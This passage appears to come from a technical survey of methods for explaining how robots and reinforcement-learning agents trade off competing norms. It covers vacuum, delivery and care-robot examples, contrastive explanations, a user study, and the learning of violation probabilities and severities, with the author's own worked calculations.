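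After every step, the robot also recalculates which past suspensions would have incurred the smallest penalty, given everything that has happened so far. This changes little for the norms in the table, but for a norm with a deadline, it could change the record of when the robot suspended the norm. An explanation that cites a particular suspension might then need correcting.

### A puddle, broken glass and a phone call

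The simulated world has two rooms. The robot starts in Room 1 and the human in Room 2, and the human switches rooms with probability 0.125 at each step. The discount factor is 0.99.

With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuums for as long as it can and then docks to recharge, briefly neglecting the floor because a dead battery would mean neglecting it forever. A second scenario adds the damage norm and a puddle that harms the robot if vacuumed but evaporates in three steps. The penalty for waiting is $1+0.99+0.99^2=2.9701$ and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits and cleans up any new messes in Room 2 in the meantime.

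Broken glass does not evaporate, damages the robot if the robot vacuums it, and injures the human each time the human enters Room 1. In the third scenario, the robot cannot warn anyone. The penalty for leaving the glass for even one step is at least $1+40{,}000\times0.125=5001$, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot vacuums.

The injury weight could be far lower without changing this choice. Over the whole future, the human would enter Room 1 about six times after discounting, so even with an injury weight of 100, leaving the glass would bring a total penalty of around 700. But with no injury norm, the robot would leave the glass forever, because the total penalty for a permanently dirty floor is only $1/(1-0.99)=100$.

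In the fourth scenario the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone. Reaching the human takes one step, and the call is still going on by then with a probability of 0.8. After the warning the human can enter Room 1 safely, so the robot leaves the glass on the floor and gives up on cleaning permanently. The total cost is

$$5\times0.99\times0.8+\frac{1}{1-0.99}=3.96+100=103.96 .$$

This is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and does not vacuum. Kasenberg and Scheutz report only the totals, and the split by norm in the next table is an addition to their analysis.

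| Option | Cleaning | Robot damage | Human injury | Interruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass for one step | 1 | 0 | 5000 | 0 | 5001 |
| Vacuum the glass | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Warn the human and leave the glass | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3.96 | 103.96 |

Two entries are approximate. The 200 for vacuuming leaves out the cleaning penalty for the first step, when the glass is on the floor whatever the robot does. The puddle calculation counts that step, and counting it here would make the cleaning difference 99 instead of 100. The first row comes from the third scenario. In the fourth, the human stays put while on the phone, so one step of delay is less dangerous, but the glass will still be there when the call ends.

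The mathematics for such a split already existed. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) define a vector of the expected violation costs of each norm. The weighted sum of these costs is the total. They compute each cost for the policy that minimises the total, as drQ does, but they use the vector to infer weights from behaviour, not for explanation.

### An explanation that leaves out the phone call

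Warning the human scores 200 better than vacuuming on robot damage, but 100 worse on cleaning and 3.96 worse on interruption. The MSX keeps only the differences needed to justify the choice, which here are the advantage on robot damage and the disadvantage on cleaning. The robot warned the human because damage to itself would have been worse than a dirty floor.

To the person on the phone, the explanation would sound like a strange excuse because it mentions neither the interruption, which is the only violation they experience, nor the injury that the warning was meant to prevent. Injury is left out because vacuuming would have prevented it just as well, so the difference in injury between the two actions is zero.

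The explanation omits the phone call partly because of a tie. Damage is the only advantage, so nothing supports the choice without it, and any single disadvantage is enough to show that this advantage is needed. Interruption and cleaning therefore satisfy the formal definition equally well, and the usual software picks cleaning because its bar is longer. A designer could reverse that preference, but then the explanation would omit the glass that the robot leaves on the floor forever.

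Comparing the warning with ignoring the glass instead is more helpful. The glass stays in both cases, so the two actions do not differ on cleaning. The warning has a large advantage on injury and a small disadvantage on interruption, and the MSX contains both, which gives the caller the explanation they need.

The caller might ask why the robot didn't wait until the end of the call. Kasenberg and Scheutz give no figure for this, but the weights allow an estimate. Leaving out discounting, interrupting a call carries a penalty of 5, and waiting carries an expected penalty of 40,000 times the chance that the human hangs up and walks onto the glass before the robot can speak. Interrupting is therefore better if that chance is above one in 8,000. Once off the phone, the human leaves the room with a probability of one in eight per step, so delaying the warning by a single step would be far too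 risky. If the robot could always speak in time, waiting would have had a lower expected penalty and the planner would have chosen it, so the model presumably includes some risk that the warning comes too late.

The 3.96 for interruption is again an average of two possible outcomes: a penalty of 4.95 if the human was still talking when the robot arrived, and none if the call had ended.

### How close the decision was

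The robot's choice to warn looks secure, at 103.96 against 200. The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others fixed, for the robot to vacuum instead. These thresholds are also calculated from the paper's figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Number | Value used | The robot vacuums instead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning weight | 1 | above 1.96 |
| Robot damage weight | 200 | below 103.96 |
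| Interruption weight | 5 | above about 126 |
| Injury weight | 40,000 | (no effect on this comparison) |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | above about 0.9949 |

The weight on interruption could be 25 times higher without changing the decision, which partly justifies leaving interruption out of the MSX, but doubling the cleaning weight would change it. The decision is most sensitive to the discount factor. At 0.995, the penalty for a permanently dirty floor is 200 instead of 100, and the total penalty for warning the human is 203.98.

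Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the total penalty for anything that lasts forever and barely affects the penalty for anything that happens once. Few owners of a vacuum robot would have an opinion on such a small change. At 0.99, half of the total penalty for the dirty floor falls within the first 69 steps. If a step took a minute, the robot would give as much weight to the next 69 minutes of dirt as to all the years that follow, and the owner may well disagree with that weighting.

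The length of a step matters for the same reason. Suppose an engineer halves it to make the simulation more precise, and correctly adjusts the discount factor to $\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$ so that the same amount of discounting applies per minute. If the cleaning weight stays at 1 per step, the total penalty for a dirty floor rises to almost 200, and the robot vacuums even though nothing about the household has changed. The weight of 1 applies at every step, while the weight of 200 in practice applies once per accident, so halving the step nearly doubles the total cleaning penalty but not the penalty for an accident.

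In their paper on inferring weights, Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts. They concede that this assumption is critical and probably false for real moral norms, but they believe the same method could use other measures of badness.

The cleaning norm is also a problem because it requires all rooms to be clean, so one piece of glass violates it as much as ten messes do. Once the robot has decided to leave the glass, it has no reason to clean anything else in either room. This doesn't come up in the phone scenario because the human makes no new messes. In a real home, the penalty for violating the norm would stay at 100 as the floors got dirtier.

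A bar of 100 for cleaning shows none of this. The owner cannot tell whether the robot gives little weight to dirt or to the distant future, and these call for different corrections. The weight on dirt is a judgement the owner could reasonably make, while the discount factor mostly keeps the sums finite. A better explanation would start with the consequence, that the glass will stay on the floor, and then give the conditions under which the robot would have vacuumed, such as a clean floor mattering twice as much or dirt in the distant future counting for more. Most people could dispute that explanation without knowing what a discount factor is.

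### Weights that only matter as ratios

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change what the robot does, so the 200 for damage matters only relative to the other weights. One accident to the robot is as bad as 40 interruptions, and one injury to a human is as bad as 200 accidents. These ratios are easier to dispute than the raw weights, since an owner might find it reasonable or absurd to equate one injury with 8,000 interrupted calls.

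We can infer even these ratios only roughly from behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method for inferring weights on a three-by-three grid, where an agent should spend its time in a good cell and avoid a bad cell on the direct route to it. Moves go in the wrong direction 20% of the time. If avoiding the bad cell matters less than 1.82 times as much as being in the good one, the agent goes straight through the bad cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5 times, it tries to go through the centre of the grid, and between 9.5 and 14 times, it keeps to the far side. Above 14 times, it gives up on the good cell.

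The agent behaves the same for every weight within a range, so the method can find the range but not the exact weight. It inferred weights of 0.668 and 0.332 for an agent that weighted both norms equally, and these lead to the same policy as equal weights. In the most cautious of the four cases, it found the right range but still got the policy wrong in some cells.

This is a reason for explanations to give thresholds instead of exact weights. Someone who learns that the vacuum robot's cleaning weight is 1 may think the designers measured it, but any value up to 1.96 would have led to the same decision.

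Weights can also be misleading when software computes them. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, start from a ranking of norms and calculate the smallest penalties that make a learning agent respect it. In one test, a simulated merchant has to reach a market before sunset and, as a lower priority, keep out of dangerous areas. The calculated penalty was 15.5 for missing the sunset and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so anyone who read the penalties as a measure of importance would get the order backwards. The more important norm presumably received the smaller penalty because the merchant also earns rewards at the market, which already give it a reason to go there. With these penalties, the merchant behaved as intended and crossed one dangerous area to arrive on time.

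### Too many norms to plan for

The 2018 planner needs time and memory that grow exponentially with the number of norms. With each physical action, the planner also chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm, which makes 16 combinations for four norms and 1,024 for ten. The number of states also multiplies, because the planner tracks one automaton per norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms and is impractical for real systems. As one remedy, they suggest finding heuristics that pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation.

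The planner also requires every transition probability in advance. The group's later system for explaining plans (2020) uses a preference ordering over norms and still requires a model of the world. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan's agent instead learns by trial and error and keeps a separate action value for each norm, so reward bars would be easy to draw. However, the preparatory step that finds the penalties is also slow, taking about two and a half hours for the merchant's two norms.

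In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) replace the tables of values with neural networks and search for suitable penalties by sampling. They also drop strict priority between norms, under which an agent can neglect even its main task to avoid a slightly higher risk of violating the top norm. Instead, they let a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a marginal loss on a higher one.

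They demonstrate the method in *Pac-Man*, on a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. But the method combines the penalties for all norms with the game's points in one reward, so the value of an action doesn't show which norm lowered it. To explain a move in terms of norms, an engineer would have to separate the penalties and train a network with one output for each, as drDQN does.

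## A delivery robot that explains the route it rejected

The most useful explanation of the vacuum robot's warning compared the warning with a specific plan the robot had rejected, but somebody had to choose that plan and work out its costs by hand. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan automated both steps in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), following an outline they had published as *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning* (2018). Their robot gives contrastive explanations, which account for a choice by comparing it with a named alternative.

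The robot has to deliver a package in an office building. It should arrive soon, avoid hitting obstacles, and keep out of areas where people would find it intrusive. At full speed it may collide with obstacles, and the chance depends on how densely they are packed. Driving is not intrusive in public areas, somewhat intrusive in semi-private areas, and very intrusive in private areas. In the example, the robot takes a longer route because the direct one is more intrusive and has a higher chance of collision.

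An RDX could not make this comparison reliably, because it assumes that the robot returns to its usual policy after a single action. If the robot turned towards the direct route at the first junction, its usual policy might be to turn round and come back. The bars would then show the effects of that detour, not of the direct route the user asked about. Sukkerd and colleagues compare complete policies instead.

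### Minutes, collisions and degrees of intrusion

The planner keeps a separate function $QA_i(s,a)$ for each concern $i$, which gives the expected total of that concern if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Under a policy $\pi$, this total is the amount from the present step plus the expected total from the next state.

$$J_i^{\pi}(s)=QA_i(s,\pi(s))+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,J_i^{\pi}(s')$$

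The robot chooses the policy with the lowest weighted sum $\sum_i k_i J_i^{\pi}$, where the weights $k_i$ express how much each concern matters. The totals are not discounted, so ten minutes in the explanation means ten actual minutes. They stay finite because a delivery ends at its destination. For tasks that never end, the method uses the average per step instead of totals.

Sukkerd and colleagues distinguish three kinds of measure, because a number that makes sense for one kind can be meaningless for another.

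| Kind of measure | Example | What the explanation gives |
|---|---|---|
| Count of events | Collisions | The expected number, such as 0.8 |
| Standard measurement | Travel time | The expected amount in ordinary units, such as 10 minutes |
| Non-standard measurement | Intrusiveness | The expected number of places at each level, such as 5 non-intrusive and 2 somewhat intrusive |

Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the designer has to invent a scale. If a semi-private area scores 1 and a private one scores 3, a total of 3 could mean three shared corridors or one person's bedroom. The planner can add these scores to compare routes, but Sukkerd and colleagues point out that the expected sum has no well-defined meaning. They instead show the user the expected count at each level, which distinguishes the corridors from the bedroom.

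The robot still decides by the sum, but a user who sees only the counts cannot tell that it treats one bedroom as equal to three corridors. Someone who thinks a bedroom is worse than any number of corridors would have to discover this disagreement from the robot's choices. An expected number of collisions is ambiguous, since 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of one collision or a 10% chance of eight.

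### Finding an alternative worth mentioning

A building has many possible routes, and comparing the chosen one with a route that is worse in every way would be useless. For each concern, the robot therefore looks for a Pareto-optimal alternative that does better on that concern while worsening the others as little as possible. It sets a limit $\theta_i$ somewhat below the chosen policy's total for concern $i$, then searches for the best overall policy within that limit. If no policy does better on that concern, the robot tells the user that the chosen route is already the best possible on it.

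The search is an optimisation over $x_{sa}$, the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. These are like the expected visits that Khan and colleagues used. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_x\ \sum_{s,a}x_{sa}\,C^{(i)}(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}x_{sa}\,QA_i(s,a)\le\theta_i .$$

The cost $C^{(i)}$ keeps the robot's own weights for the other concerns and gives concern $i$ only a small weight, so that the search doesn't return a route that could do better on concern $i$ without doing worse on the others. Further constraints make the numbers describe a real journey by requiring the robot to leave every state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. A yes-or-no variable for each state and action limits the robot to one action in each state. These variables make the problem a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation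 in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The care robot is a simple test case. It chose to cross the ward, which already has the lowest possible privacy and lateness costs, so only the risk of injury can improve. With a limit just below 2%, both the private rooms and waiting qualify. The rooms have the lower cost on the other norms, at 3 against 6, so they become the alternative. Sukkerd and colleagues put the result into a fixed template, which for this case would produce something like this:

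> I could lower the chance of injury from 2% to 0.1% by going through the private rooms. However, this would be very intrusive at one location, and I decided the lower risk was not worth the intrusion.

The last sentence gives no weights, but the amounts before it put limits on them. In one of their examples, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because its expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. If the routes are equally intrusive, the robot must treat a collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of travel. Suppose it also rejects an equally intrusive route that takes 4 minutes longer and has 0.2 fewer expected collisions. Then it treats a collision as at most as bad as 20 minutes of travel. A user who would accept at most a two-minute delay to avoid hitting a chair can see that the robot gives collisions more weight than they do.

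If the limit is only just below the chosen route's total, the alternative may be nearly identical to that route, and the user learns little from the comparison. If the limit is too strict, there may be no route that satisfies it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore suggest treating the limit as a target that a route may miss, for a penalty, as long as it still improves on the chosen route. With a target of zero expected injuries for the care robot, the route through the rooms would miss by 0.001 and waiting would meet the target. The search would pick the rooms if the penalty is below 3,000 per expected injury, and waiting if it is higher. Sukkerd and colleagues leave open how to choose the target and the penalty, but suggest that the target could come from the user's question.

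They do not discuss a further problem. The search uses the robot's weights for the other concerns, so it can miss the alternative that the user would prefer. Imagine a nurse who assigns a severity of 400 to an injury, 10 to an intrusion and 6 to late medicine. By her numbers, the expected severity is 8 for the ward, 10.4 for the rooms and 6 for waiting, so she would want the robot to wait. But the explanation mentions only the rooms, which she likes less than the ward, so she would wrongly conclude that the robot had chosen well. She would have seen her mistake if the explanation had included a second alternative, computed with different weights.

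### Whether people could tell that the robot disagreed with them

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to test the explanations. They excluded seven who gave invalid answers, which left 49 participants without explanations and 50 with them. Each participant received a list of prices for the three concerns, such as $1 for every second of travel, and judged whether each of three delivery plans was the best available by those prices. There were 16 price lists with three scenarios each, for a total of 48 different items, and the participants gave 297 answers.

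The robot had planned with the participant's weights in half of the scenarios and with different, randomly chosen weights in the rest. This design matters because an explanation that only makes the robot sound sensible would help people approve good plans but make them worse at rejecting bad ones.

All participants saw the map and the proposed route, with its estimated travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. The group given explanations also saw one to three alternative routes, with the gains and losses of each. The experiment therefore tested the value of learning about rejected routes.

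The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. Sukkerd and colleagues describe this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Their regression gives the actual probabilities. If $E$ is 1 for people with explanations and $M$ is 1 when the robot's weights do not match the participant's, the probability $p$ of a correct answer satisfies

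$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=0.75+1.34\,E-1.01\,M .$$

For a typical participant and a typical item, this works out as follows.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shared the participant's preferences | 68% | 89% |
| Robot did not share them | 44% | 75% |

Explanations helped people catch three out of four plans from a robot with the wrong priorities, up from no better than chance. This improvement, in the bottom row, matters more for safety than the one in the top row, and it is good evidence that the explanations did more than persuade. The model assumes that explanations multiply the odds by the same factor in both rows. Sukkerd and colleagues tested this and found no significant difference between the rows, though a study of this size could have missed a modest one.

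Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.74. Without explanations, people were about equally confident whether the robot's priorities were right or wrong, at roughly 2.8. That is worrying because they could not tell when to doubt the robot. A combined score from −4 to 4 rewarded confidence in correct answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. For robots with the wrong priorities, the regression estimate of this score was −0.24 without explanations and 1.48 with them.

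It is less clear how well this applies in a hospital or an office. The participants were given a weight for every outcome, so those with explanations could add up the total for each alternative on a calculator and look for a lower one. Few people know how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a collision. The task measured whether people could compare options using known weights, which is only part of understanding why a robot took a risk.

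Participants also judged the plan on expected collisions, without seeing an outcome such as a late package or a collision. A participant who had just watched a collision might have judged the same plan more harshly, whether or not it was the best one by their own weighting of the violations. The study did not test how well these explanations would hold up against outcome bias.

### When the cheapest policy is a coin toss

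Without the rule of one action per state, many of the alternatives would involve chance, because a limit on one cost often makes a randomised policy optimal.

Under the 1% cap on the care robot's chance of injury, the private rooms are the best single route, with a chance of 0.1% and an expected violation cost of 3.1. But the robot can use up the unused allowance by sometimes taking the ward. If $q$ is the probability of taking the ward, the cap requires

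$$0.02\,q+0.001\,(1-q)\le 0.01,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q\le\frac{0.009}{0.019}\approx 0.47 .$$

Taking the ward instead of the rooms lowers the expected cost of a trip by 1.1, so the optimal policy takes the ward as often as the injury cap allows, about 47% of the time, and the rooms otherwise. Its expected cost is $0.47\times2+0.53\times3.1\approx2.58$ per trip, and it would cause about ten injuries over a thousand trips.

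A manager responsible for all thousand trips might find this reasonable, but it is much harder to defend to a patient whom the robot knocked over on one of them. When the robot entered the ward, the chance of injury was 2%, twice the limit. The robot kept to the limit only in the sense that it could as easily have gone through the rooms in the same situation, because it chose its route at random.

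Reward bars can't give a better reason for the robot's choice. At the best mixture, the robot behaves as if the severity of injury were about 158, the threshold at which the ward's advantage of 3 on privacy cancels its disadvantage on injury and the two routes score the same. The bars therefore show why both routes are acceptable, but not why the robot took this one. Replacing chance with a fixed rota, such as using the ward on 47 of every 100 trips, would produce the same average, but the patient could still ask why the rota had put the robot in the ward that day.

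Sukkerd and colleagues exclude randomised alternatives because the robot carries out a delivery plan only once, so an average over many attempts is a poor fit, and because a deterministic route is easier to describe. To fit a randomised alternative into the template sentence, the robot would have to tell the user that it could have reduced the expected number of collisions by sometimes taking another corridor, and the user could not draw that route on a map.

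Excluding them increases computing time. In *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024) analysed how hard it is to find a policy that satisfies several such limits. If the software has a full list of states and the policy may choose actions at random, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For deterministic policies the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. They still use deterministic policies because these are generally preferred in practical applications.

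### Explaining what no policy can do

The delivery robot's explanation covers at most three alternatives to one plan. People sometimes need an overview of what is possible, for example before deciding how strict a cap should be. Steinmetz and colleagues provide one by listing which wishes cannot be satisfied together.

The running example is an aircraft flying across a small grid to an airport. On every move, the wind has a one-in-five chance of pushing it into the cell to the left of its target. The pilot wants to avoid a thunderstorm and an area of heavy traffic. Without wind, each wish would be either satisfied or not, but the wind makes the outcome uncertain, so each wish needs a threshold, such as avoiding the storm with a probability of at least 0.7.

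Among deterministic policies that reach the airport, the highest probability of avoiding the storm is about 0.78, but the policy that achieves it avoids the traffic with a probability of only 0.168. A slightly less cautious policy avoids the storm with a probability of 0.752 and the traffic with a probability of 0.36. Steinmetz and colleagues conclude that a pilot who demands any chance of avoiding the storm cannot also demand more than a 0.36 chance of avoiding the traffic. Limits on travel time also rule out some options. If the expected flight time must be at most 3 steps, avoiding the storm is impossible, while a limit of 5 steps allows a 0.752 probability of avoiding it.

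The overview could help a ward manager who wants the care robot to be safe, discreet and punctual. It would show that a zero chance of injury excludes punctual delivery, whatever the severities are. The manager would then know that the problem is caused by the building or the timetable and that reweighting the norms would not help. But the limits hold only for deterministic policies. Choosing between two routes by coin toss averages their chances of each violation, which can satisfy a pair of thresholds that neither route satisfies alone.

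The number of combinations of wishes also grows quickly. Once the software finds that one set of wishes is impossible, it can skip any stricter set, which must be impossible too. Alternatively, it can compute every non-dominated deterministic policy first and then look up the answer to each question.

### Choosing from a set of learned policies

Multi-objective reinforcement learning often produces a set of policies, one for each way of balancing the objectives, from which a person must choose. A list of each policy's expected returns is hard to choose from if it is long, and it may hide differences in behaviour. *Navigating Trade-offs* (Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two ways of managing a water system that have similar expected returns but very different risks of disaster.

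The method groups policies by both their totals and their behaviour. It represents behaviour by running each policy fifty times and keeping the five states where the choice of action matters most, meaning those with the largest gap between the highest and lowest action values. It then searches for groupings in which policies in the same group are similar in both respects, and offers several that weight totals and behaviour differently.

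Osika and colleagues looked closely at a simulated highway, where a car should drive fast, avoid collisions and keep to the right. Training produced 12 policies, all of which avoided collisions well, so the remaining trade-off was between speed and keeping right. Grouping the policies by their totals gave almost entirely different groups from grouping them by behaviour. Three fast policies had similar totals, but two overtook readily while the third stayed far behind the car in front and overtook very cautiously, which Osika and colleagues consider potentially dangerous on a real road. This difference could not be seen from the totals alone.

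For people without technical training, Osika and colleagues suggest showing one representative policy from each group. The person could use that policy or a random mixture of the policies in the group. The mixture brings back the problem of the coin toss. With a mixture from the fast group, a car would hang back on one trip and overtake readily on the next, and a passenger who asked why would get no good answer.

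They have not tested whether the groups help people choose, and they call user studies a critical next step. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) provides some evidence from a related task, in which people judged whether an updated agent was better than the old one. People who saw demonstrations highlighting the differences between the two agents judged the updated agent's overall quality most accurately. Those who saw both agents in the situation they had given feedback on were better at judging that situation. This suggests explaining a single delivery and explaining a robot's general priorities may call for different examples.

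### Which behaviour produces the trade-off

The totals for a chosen policy don't show which of its habits produce them. To find these habits, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, record 25 runs of a trained agent, cut them into overlapping 20-step pieces, and group similar pieces. They train one copy of the agent on all the pieces, and further copies that are each trained without one group. If a copy without a habit gains on one objective and loses on another, the habit was part of how the agent balanced them.

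In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had to be fast and save energy, with equal weight on both. Removing a group of short, slow hops raised the speed score by 34% and lowered the energy-saving score by 15%. Removing a group of long strides lowered speed by 29% and raised energy saving by 11%. Both results make sense, but a third group also looked like fast strides, and removing it raised speed by 24% when it should have lowered it. The discussion in *TREX* also reverses the result for the slow hops, describing a gain in energy saving where the table shows a gain in speed.

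These effect sizes should be read cautiously, because the tables don't report variation between training runs and the copies do not always match the original agent. For a simulated swimmer with equal weights, the copy trained on everything scored 23% lower than the original on distance, a gap about as large as the apparent effect of some habits. With more weight on speed, removing any group made little difference to either the runner or the swimmer. The method also requires training a new agent for every group.

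Rare norm violations pose a problem. If the care robot always crossed the ward, there would be about a 60% chance of no injuries in 25 trips. The recordings would include whatever habit caused the injuries, but showing that it mattered by comparing the copies would take many more runs.

### Letting the user ask for a different policy

In the delivery robot example, the software decides which alternatives to mention. *Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries* (Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, 2026) instead lets the user describe the alternative. The user writes a preference in a version of the temporal logic that Kasenberg and Scheutz used for norms, adapted to runs that end. The software then learns a set of policies that trade off the new preference against staying close to the original behaviour. At each step, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing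 what the original policy would do and −5 for anything else. The method doesn't need access to the original rewards or action values.

In one grid world, the original policy walks along a cliff to its goal and ignores a treasure. A user asks that the agent eventually collect the treasure and always stay away from cliff edges. The result is four policies: the original, one for each wish, and one that grants both and differs the most from the original. On another map, the treasure is next to a cliff and no policy in the set grants both wishes, so the user learns that they conflict there.

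A user's request can also expose a fault in the original policy. In a simulated restaurant, a waiter takes 27 steps to serve two tables and clear them when they get dirty. A user asks that both tables never be dirty at the same time. The new policy meets this request in 25 steps, so the original policy had no good reason to leave both tables dirty, and it would have been wrong to justify that behaviour by its expected rewards.

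The distance from the original counts actions, which can be misleading. A care robot that differs from the original at only one junction might enter a private room as a result, while one that differs at ten might only take a different lift. A request such as "always stay out of private rooms" raises another problem. The agent loses a point for the first violation and nothing for later ones, so once it has entered one private room, that preference gives it no reason to avoid the next. Lequen and colleagues want to let users distinguish a rule that fails at the first breach from one that the agent should obey as often as possible.

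Their method also assumes that each action has only one possible result. In a real ward the robot can rarely rule out an outcome completely, so a nurse's request would need to include a probability, as the pilot's wishes did. A nurse who asked for a robot that never enters a room at night might face several policies with different chances of entering, and would still have to decide which chance was low enough. They tested the method on grids with up to 576 states and not on people.

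## Separating how likely, how severe and how soon a violation is

Very different events can have the same expected cost, as with the delivery robot's 0.8 collisions, so every bar in an RDX is ambiguous. The care robot's injury bar for the ward is 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, each of these risks has an expected cost of 2.

| What may happen | Chance | Severity | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury | 2% | 100 | Now |
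| An intrusion | 100% | 2 | Now |
| Twenty people disturbed at once | 10% | 1 each | Now |
| An injury | about 2.2% | 100 | In ten steps |

A patient would want to know how likely, how severe and how soon a violation is. She can't get this from the action value, because the learning rule combines all three into one number at every update. The robot has to learn them separately.

### A value that is a probability

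*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) shows that an agent can learn the chance of a disaster in the same way as it learns any other value. In one example, a chemical plant may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. A designer could attach a large penalty to the explosion, and the controller would generally avoid it, but nobody could tell from the controller's value how likely an explosion was. Geibel and Wysotzki also consider it inappropriate to weigh an explosion that could kill people against the plant's yield.

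They therefore add a separate cost, which is 1 when the process enters an error state, such as an explosion, and 0 otherwise. An error ends the run, so a run's total cost is 1 if it ends in an error and 0 if it doesn't. Without discounting, the value of this cost is the average total over runs, which is the probability of an error.

A robot usually carries on after breaking a norm, so a signal of 1 per violation would count later violations too. To count only the first, the state can include a flag for each norm that is 0 until the robot first breaks the norm and 1 from then on. Let $c_{n,t}$ be 1 at the step when the flag for norm $n$ changes and 0 otherwise. The probability that the robot breaks the norm at some point after taking action $a$ is then an ordinary action value, which the robot can learn with a drQ-style update without the discount.

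$$P_n^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}c_{n,t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

$$P_n(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,P_n(s,a)+\alpha\big[c_n+P_n(s',a')\big]$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the robot's own policy takes next.

The flag belongs in the state because the future cost depends on it. In an example from *SCPO* (2023), an agent may incur a total cost of up to 5 in a ten-step episode, but its state does not record the cost so far, so it has to guess when it has reached the limit. With the running total in its state, it can follow a deterministic rule. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites 2011 work by Xu and Mannor that tracks accumulated reward for a similar purpose.

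The flagged cost should be used only for the explanation. A robot penalized only for its first intrusion would have no reason to avoid a second, and Lequen and colleagues' agent had this problem too. The robot can keep choosing actions by its usual costs while it learns the probabilities in a separate table.

Severity follows by division. If $W_n$ is the total severity of the robot's violations of norm $n$ in one run, its average over the runs that contain a violation is

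$$\mathbb{E}[W_n\mid \text{norm } n \text{ broken}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[W_n]}{P_n}.$$

For the ward this gives a severity of $2/0.02=100$, and for the certain intrusion in the table $2/1=2$. When violations are rare, a small error in the estimated probability can change the result a lot. The private rooms have an expected injury cost of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of injury, which again gives 100, but if the robot has learned the chance as 0.05%, the severity comes out as 200.

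The result is still an average. Suppose the ward's 2% consists of a 1.8% chance of a bruise, with a severity of 10, and a 0.2% chance of a broken hip, with a severity of 910. The average severity is 100, though neither injury has that severity. A designer who cares about the difference can treat bruises and fractures as separate events, each with its own probability, much as Sukkerd and colleagues counted the places at each level of intrusiveness.

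Some robots already explain their actions with learned probabilities. The robot in *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) justifies an action by the probability that it will lead to completing the task, because Q-values mean little to people without a background in machine learning. One of the paper's methods keeps a table of these probabilities and updates it with experience, using a flag that marks success when the task ends, as *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) describes. Another method converts the Q-value directly into a probability, but the result is only a rough guide, since a certain but distant success and an unlikely but near one may have the same Q-value.

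Without the flag, the reported quantity is the expected number of violations, which can differ a lot from the probability of a violation. If the care robot enters a private room on one trip in ten and stays for five steps, the expected number of violations is 0.5 and the probability is 0.1. Counts are useful for training because they give the agent a finer signal than a yes or no, as *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. The probability can never exceed the expected count, so a low expected count also guarantees a low probability. Averages over time don't give this guarantee. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces limits on probability with limits on cumulative cost, and notes that meeting the averaged limit is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

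### The same risk, further away

The reported probability is correct only if the discount factor is 1. A 2% chance of injury ten steps ahead, discounted at 0.99, becomes $0.02\times0.99^{10}\approx0.018$, so the robot would report 1.8%. At a hundred steps it would report 0.7%. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the discounted risk can never exceed the real one, so any error makes the action look safer than it is.

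Discounting also distorts the severity. If the bruises in the ward happen at once and the broken hips a hundred steps later, the discounted expected cost is about 0.85 and the discounted probability about 1.9%. Dividing the cost by the probability gives a severity of 45 instead of 100, because the worse injuries are discounted more heavily.

Geibel and Wysotzki had a practical reason to discount risk, since learning may oscillate and never settle if their algorithm discounts value but not risk. The algorithm looks for the highest-value policy whose risk stays under a limit. It starts from the lowest-risk policy and gradually gives more weight to value until the risk in some state exceeds the limit. They suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking a second, undiscounted estimate against the limit. On a grid with dangerous cells along two edges and a limit of 13%, the highest-value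 policy broke the limit in two cells, and their algorithm found a policy that kept to it in every cell outside the danger zone. An explanation needs only the undiscounted estimate, and the oscillation doesn't arise because the robot's policy is already fixed.

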